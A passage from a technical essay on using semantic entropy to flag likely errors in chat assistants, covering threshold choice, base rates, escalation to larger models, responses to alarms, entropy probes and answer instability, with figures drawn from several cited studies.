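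This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose research agents' stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.85, but that figure is for the last step, while Lin and colleagues assessed confidence at points along the way. Li and colleagues also found that no signal computed during the run had an average AUROC above 0.70, even with 90% of the steps complete. The agents' changes of direction help explain this. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before an agent's last change, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

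Li and colleagues also compared two versions of semantic entropy on the final answers of long tasks, which few studies have done. The version that uses token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.75 and did worse than discrete semantic entropy in all six settings. This is consistent with the argument for counting replies in each cluster when the replies are long. On a set of expert-level exam questions, discrete semantic entropy also beat stated confidence for both models tested, by 0.02 and 0.08.

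These scores measure differences between complete runs, so they can't be calculated until the runs end. The results with agents suggest that uncertainty at an early turn is a poor predictor of the final outcome if the approach may still change. The approach has fewer chances to change in a short chat about a door than in an 80-step search, so semantic entropy may be more informative in the chat. Testing this would require a study with repeated samples at every turn.

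## Setting an alarm threshold and acting on it

Using semantic entropy as an alarm requires a threshold and an action to take when a turn scores above it. AUROC is little help in choosing the threshold because it measures only how well the score ranks turns. The right threshold depends on how often the assistant fails and on what happens after an alarm, so it has to be chosen using conversations from the application itself.

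### Labelling failures

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before computing any entropy. For Mara's assistant, a failure could be advice that would spoil the door, or a change of advice when she has given no new information. A threshold tuned to catch bad advice may be useless for catching such changes, since the entropy can be zero both before and after the advice changes.

The label should describe the reply the user received, but question-answering studies often grade a different answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares grading a separate greedy answer, as Kuhn and colleagues did, with grading the model's most probable meaning. The paper recommends the second convention because the answer and the uncertainty then come from the same distribution. Neither convention suits an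 assistant that sends one randomly sampled reply. If six of ten replies give Mara good advice and she receives one of the other four, both conventions could still record a success.

Refusals need their own label. *The Illusion of Progress* counts every refusal as a hallucination, which is defensible for trivia, but an assistant that asks for a photograph before advising on a door may be doing the right thing. The three people who labelled each answer in that paper's human check agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on chat advice will probably be lower. Labellers shouldn't see the entropy, because it may influence them.

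### Splitting the data by conversation

The turns used to choose the threshold can't also be used to test it, and all turns of one conversation belong on the same side of the split. The history at turn 7 of Mara's conversation contains turns 1 to 6. If turn 6 is in the training set and turn 7 is in the test set, the test partly measures how well the threshold fits a conversation already used to choose it. The problem is worse for a trained classifier, which could learn to recognise the conversation. Reruns of a conversation and conversations built from the same template should also stay together.

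Turns from one conversation also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated turns. If failures at two turns of the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, then n turns from conversations of m turns each are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent turns. With 50 conversations of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 turns are worth about 208. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole conversations. The number of failures matters as well. If a test set contains 50 failures and the alarm catches 30, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%, even if all 50 are independent.

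### Baselines that cost less

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute, so it has to outperform scores that need almost none, such as reply length, turn number, the model's token confidence and plain disagreement between extracted answers. A fair comparison sets every score's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, then counts the failures each one detects.

Reply length alone is a fairly strong baseline for detecting bad replies. When *The Illusion of Progress* gave models example answers and used a language model as the grader, the length of a single reply had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also rose with length, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.63, so comparing replies of similar length would help show whether it still separates good ones from bad ones.

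The performance of token confidence varies more across kinds of question. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* reports that, for one model, length-normalised token entropy from a single run had an AUROC of 0.57 on one question set and 0.78 on another.

### A study of escalation

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, by three researchers at Cisco, tests semantic entropy as an alarm for escalating questions from a small model to a large one. Its subtitle refers to "Five Ways to Fool Yourself". The paper doesn't number them, but its discussion warns against five mistakes: leaving the target unstated, omitting a difficulty baseline, using a benchmark where escalation can't help, hiding the cost of sampling, and generalising from one benchmark.

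It matters whether the alarm targets errors by the small model or cases where escalating would help, because escalation helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. When both are wrong, the small model's samples may disagree just as much, but the alarm achieves nothing. The table gives the AUROC for each target on 250 elementary mathematics problems, with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters and ten samples per problem.

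| Score | Small model wrong | Small wrong, large right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Failure rate at similar difficulty | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The last two rows are the study's main control, because a score that only tracks difficulty will look good on any benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Difficulty here is the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a real system couldn't know in advance. Even so, semantic entropy identified the small model's mistakes much better than difficulty did. The last row uses the rate of the target event among problems of similar difficulty. The researchers added it because escalation should help most at middling difficulty, where only the large model succeeds, and ranking by difficulty can't put those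 problems first.

On a synthetic arithmetic benchmark, the same kind of control found the small model's errors about as well as semantic entropy did. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another, using ten samples and an entailment judge. Multiplying the number of digits in a question by the number of operations gave 0.84 and 0.83, and takes only a line of code. A comparable control for Mara's assistant would be the topic, or the number of conditions in her question.

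The third mistake is not checking how much any alarm could gain. A perfect router beats always using the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. These made up 8.8% of the mathematics problems but only 2.1% of the synthetic ones. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, a small trial found no such questions, and both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. The researchers conclude that those questions need retrieval, because neither model knows the answers.

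That trial also exposed a grading fault. The software searched only the last sentence of each reply for the answer, which was often in an earlier sentence. Grading the full reply raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%. The low scores had made the model look weak, so it is worth reading a few dozen graded turns by hand before trusting any labels.

Sampling has to be paid for on every question, including those that never escalate. If the small model writes k replies, a share r of questions escalates, and one large-model reply costs γ times a small one, the average cost is k + rγ. Routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if

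γ > k / (1 − r)

The most accurate setting drew ten samples per question and escalated 56% of questions to the large model. Routing at that setting would break even only if the large model used about 23 times as much compute per answer as the small one. The researchers estimated the ratio at about 12 from parameter counts, so routing used 39% more compute than sending every question to the large model.

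With five samples instead of ten, the AUROC for the small model's errors was almost unchanged (0.865 compared with 0.862 in the same test), but with three it fell to 0.79. With five samples, one routing policy was slightly cheaper than always using the large model and more accurate (52.0% compared with 48.4%). That lead is nine problems out of 250, and the operating point was chosen on those same problems, so a new test might not reproduce it.

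Several findings reversed between benchmarks. Token confidence was worse than guessing on synthetic arithmetic but better than guessing on the mathematics problems. The researchers also tried a method that needs less compute, which looks up similar past questions and checks how the models did on them. It predicted whether the large model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.91 on synthetic arithmetic and 0.52 on the mathematics problems. The researchers had forecast this drop because questions that looked alike were almost always equally hard in the synthetic benchmark, but not in the mathematics one.

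The researchers also got a misleadingly high AUROC from a small sample. It was 0.93 in a pilot of 15 questions and fell to between 0.83 and 0.87 with 96. Running the same 96 questions twice changed the AUROC by 0.04, so they treat smaller differences as noise. The positive result for semantic entropy comes from one pair of models and one set of standalone questions. The controls also apply to dialogue, but the AUROC may well be different there.

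### Base rates

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 turns, of which 5% are wrong. The alarm catches 60% of the wrong turns and also goes off at 10% of the sound ones. That gives 30 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the precision (the share of alarms that point to a real error) is only 24%. It depends heavily on how common errors are, even if the alarm itself stays the same:

| Turns that are wrong | True alarms per 1,000 turns | False alarms per 1,000 turns | Precision |
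|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) obtained almost exactly these catch and false-alarm rates. They ran each of 130 prompts five times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, giving 520 prompt-model pairs. An alarm triggered by any disagreement among the five answers would have caught 61 of the 101 errors (60%) and flagged 38 of the 419 right answers (9%). Its precision would have been 62%, but that depends on the 19% error rate. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same catch and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 26%. A benchmark harder than real use therefore overstates an alarm's precision.

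False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 10% per turn, and assuming turns are independent, 88% of error-free 20-turn conversations raise at least one alarm. If 5% of turns contain errors, 96% of the conversations with an error do too, so knowing that a conversation raised an alarm barely helps to tell whether it contains an error. To limit alarms to 10% of error-free conversations, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% per turn.

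In practice, alarms at different turns aren't independent, because a topic that produces varied replies at one turn will often do so at the next. This clustering lowers the 88%. In the extreme case, where the alarm goes off at every turn of one conversation in ten and never in the others, the figure falls to 10%. Finding the true figure for an application requires counting how many of its own sound conversations set off the alarm.

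### Choosing the threshold

A threshold is worth using if the errors it catches matter more than the good replies it interrupts. In the example, there are 95 false alarms for 30 true ones, so acting on alarms is worthwhile if stopping one error matters more than avoiding about 3.2 needless interruptions. That is probably the case for advice on lead paint but may not be for advice on which brush to use. This suggests using a low threshold for actions that cause little disruption, such as a background search, and a higher one for anything the user notices.

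Entropy computed from a few samples can take only a few values, so many thresholds are equivalent. Five answers can't produce an entropy between 0 and 0.50, so a system that answers only when the entropy is at or below the threshold will behave the same at every threshold from 0 to 0.5, answering only when all five agree. This is why Arana and colleagues found identical results across that range, though they interpreted them as a sign of robustness. The next possible rule also accepts a four-to-one split. Using it raised the share of questions answered from 81% to 94% and lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%.

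A threshold depends on the settings used to choose it. Small samples give entropy estimates that are too low, so a threshold chosen with ten samples is too high when using five. Changing the model version, temperature or clustering prompt also requires a new threshold.

### Responses to an alarm

An alarm shows that the replies disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the reason.

| Response | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
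|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Nothing, but it keeps a doubtful answer from the user | The user's need for an answer |
| Ask the user to clarify | An ambiguous or incomplete request | Missing knowledge |
| Retrieve sources | Missing or outdated knowledge | Ambiguity, faulty reasoning |
| Restart from a summary | Confusion from a long history or the assistant's earlier mistakes | Missing knowledge |
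| Pass to a person | Most failures, if the person has the expertise and time | Delay and expense |

The meaning clusters often show which row applies. If half of the replies sampled for Mara give the drying time for primer and half give it for paint, the assistant should ask which she means. If they give four different drying times for the same primer, it should look up the manufacturer's instructions. If they suggest ten names for her kitten, it should do nothing.

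Direct evidence supports withholding flagged replies. When Arana and colleagues kept only the unanimous answers, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 90.5%. In the remaining 40 errors, a model had repeated the same wrong answer in all five samples, so no threshold on disagreement could catch them. In the 1,000-turn example, withholding every flagged reply would lower the error rate among delivered replies from 5% to 2.3%, but it would also block 95 good ones.

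Arana and colleagues also asked the model again, telling it to reason step by step. Doing this only for unstable answers raised accuracy to 92.3%, and doing it for every answer raised accuracy to 100%. A score of 100% means the new prompt corrected every wrong answer and left every right one correct. The four models had originally answered only 60% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so a perfect score is hard to believe and may come from a grading error. I would not rely on it as evidence that re-prompting works.

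A clarifying question helps when the model's answers disagree because the request is ambiguous. Once Mara says which product she means, most of the entropy disappears, as the earlier calculation for primer and paint showed. If the model lacks reliable information about the drying time, its answers will vary as much as before. Asking is easy for the software, but it annoys users if it happens at a tenth of all sound turns.

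The evidence for retrieval is strong when the source contains the answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Elsewhere the paper reports 65% accuracy for this model on the same dataset without passages, so the 26% baseline seems unusually low, and the prompt may explain part of the gain. A real search will also sometimes return the wrong passage, and Tran's results suggest that a passage without the answer helps little. Retrieval can also correct errors that the model makes consistently, but these errors have low entropy and will never trigger the alarm, so it is better to retrieve every time for high-stakes questions.

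Restarting the conversation from a summary addresses a different fault, in which the history misleads the model. ERGO recovered most of the performance lost over several turns by restarting, though it used token entropy rather than semantic entropy as its trigger. The summary should contain the user's messages and omit the assistant's replies, which may carry the mistake into the new conversation.

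Passing a turn to a person can repair the widest range of failures, but people are slow. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the 125 alarms in the example take more than six hours, or 12.5 minutes for every error found. The closest automated equivalent is passing the turn to a larger model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, using semantic entropy to choose which questions to escalate raised accuracy by up to nine points over escalating the same number at random. At that setting, the small model had already answered 13.5% of the escalated problems correctly, and on 4.3% escalation replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Any intervention that changes the reply can do this harm, so a trial should count the good replies it spoils as well as the bad ones it repairs.

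### The running cost

Drawing ten samples at each of 20 turns adds 200 replies, or 180 if the user is sent one of the ten each time. The judge may also have to compare up to 45 pairs of replies at each turn, or 900 over the conversation. The samples can run in parallel, and many systems can process the shared history once and reuse it, but the user still waits for the slowest sample and the judge unless the check runs after the reply is sent. If the model reasons before replying, each sample also includes new reasoning, which may be much longer than the reply.

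Taking fewer samples saves money. Five may be enough for ranking, as they were in the escalation study, and the Bayesian estimator can stop early on easy turns. But if a model gives different advice to one user in ten, three samples will all agree 73% of the time, and the inconsistency won't show.

One can also sample only on turns flagged by a first score that takes less compute. If that score flags a quarter of the turns, a 20-turn conversation needs 50 extra replies. Sampling can't catch the wrong turns that the first score misses. If the first score flags 80% of the wrong turns and sampling catches 60% of those, the two together catch 48% of the wrong turns.

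Discrete semantic entropy takes nearly as much computation as the standard version and is nearly as accurate. For Falcon 7B, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that the two versions' AUROCs differed by at most 0.013 on each of five question sets.

### Semantic entropy probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, so that nobody has to sample replies once the probe is in use. Their training procedure has four steps:

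1. Generate one greedy reply to each training question and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more replies at a temperature of 1.0 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label each question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that minimises the squared distance of the scores from the average of their own group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

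If h is the hidden state and w and b are the fitted weights and offset, the probe's output is

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w·h + b)])

The training doesn't need answers labeled right or wrong, so the questions could come from an application's own logs. But training on 2,000 questions, the number used for short answers, requires 20,000 samples, as many as monitoring 100 conversations of 20 turns each.

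The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. An assistant could use this early prediction to decide whether to search for sources or ask the user a question before answering.

Kossen and colleagues compared probes trained to predict semantic entropy with probes trained to predict whether answers were right. The two kinds were about equally good at finding wrong answers on familiar question sets. On new question sets, the entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. They still did worse than sampling. The longest replies in the study averaged about 100 characters, shorter than most chat replies.

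The researchers also noticed that a probe can score well by recognising the type of question. Very high scores on biomedical questions probably arose because some of them were yes-or-no questions, which allow few meanings and so tend to have low entropy. In chat, where a request for dinner ideas can follow a question about paint, this shortcut would always be available, so a probe needs to be tested within each type of request.

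Later results are mixed. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, averaged over several small models, the AUROCs were:

| Score | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from samples | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.66 | 0.62 |

On MedicalQA, the probe lost most of the benefit of sampling and did no better than the answer's probability, which needs no training.

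Other kinds of hidden-state probe also have trouble with unfamiliar data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports gains mainly on the datasets used for training and calls reliable transfer to new ones an open challenge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that success on short answers doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. Both studies trained their probes to detect hallucinations, not entropy, but their results are a reason to train entropy probes on real chat replies. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes a "Semantic Entropy Probe" (SEP), but it was trained on whether answers were correct, so its scores don't test the SEP method of Kossen and colleagues.

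A probe requires access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide, and each new model version requires a new probe. A probe also returns only a single number, not sampled replies that could show, for example, that half were about primer and half about paint. Without those replies, choosing how to respond to an alarm becomes guesswork.

### Answer instability

Arana and colleagues propose a simpler substitute. They extract the final answer from each sample, such as a number or an option letter, group the answers by exact match, and compute the entropy over the groups. This method needs no judge but still requires multiple samples. Its AUROC for finding errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the four models.

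The paper reports that answer instability did about as well as semantic entropy, but little can be learned from the comparison because both measures grouped answers by exact matching. The paper calls them functionally equivalent for these tasks.

The highest AUROC, 0.96, came from tasks with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The extracted "answer" for these tasks was whether the reply met the constraint, so the score depended on the same check that decided whether the reply was right. A system that can run this check doesn't need an alarm. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics problems.

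Answer instability is a suitable measure for turns that end in a number, a date or a choice from a list. In ordinary advice, two replies rarely use the same words, so nearly every turn would set off the alarm unless a fixed test question limited the answers to "yes" and "no".
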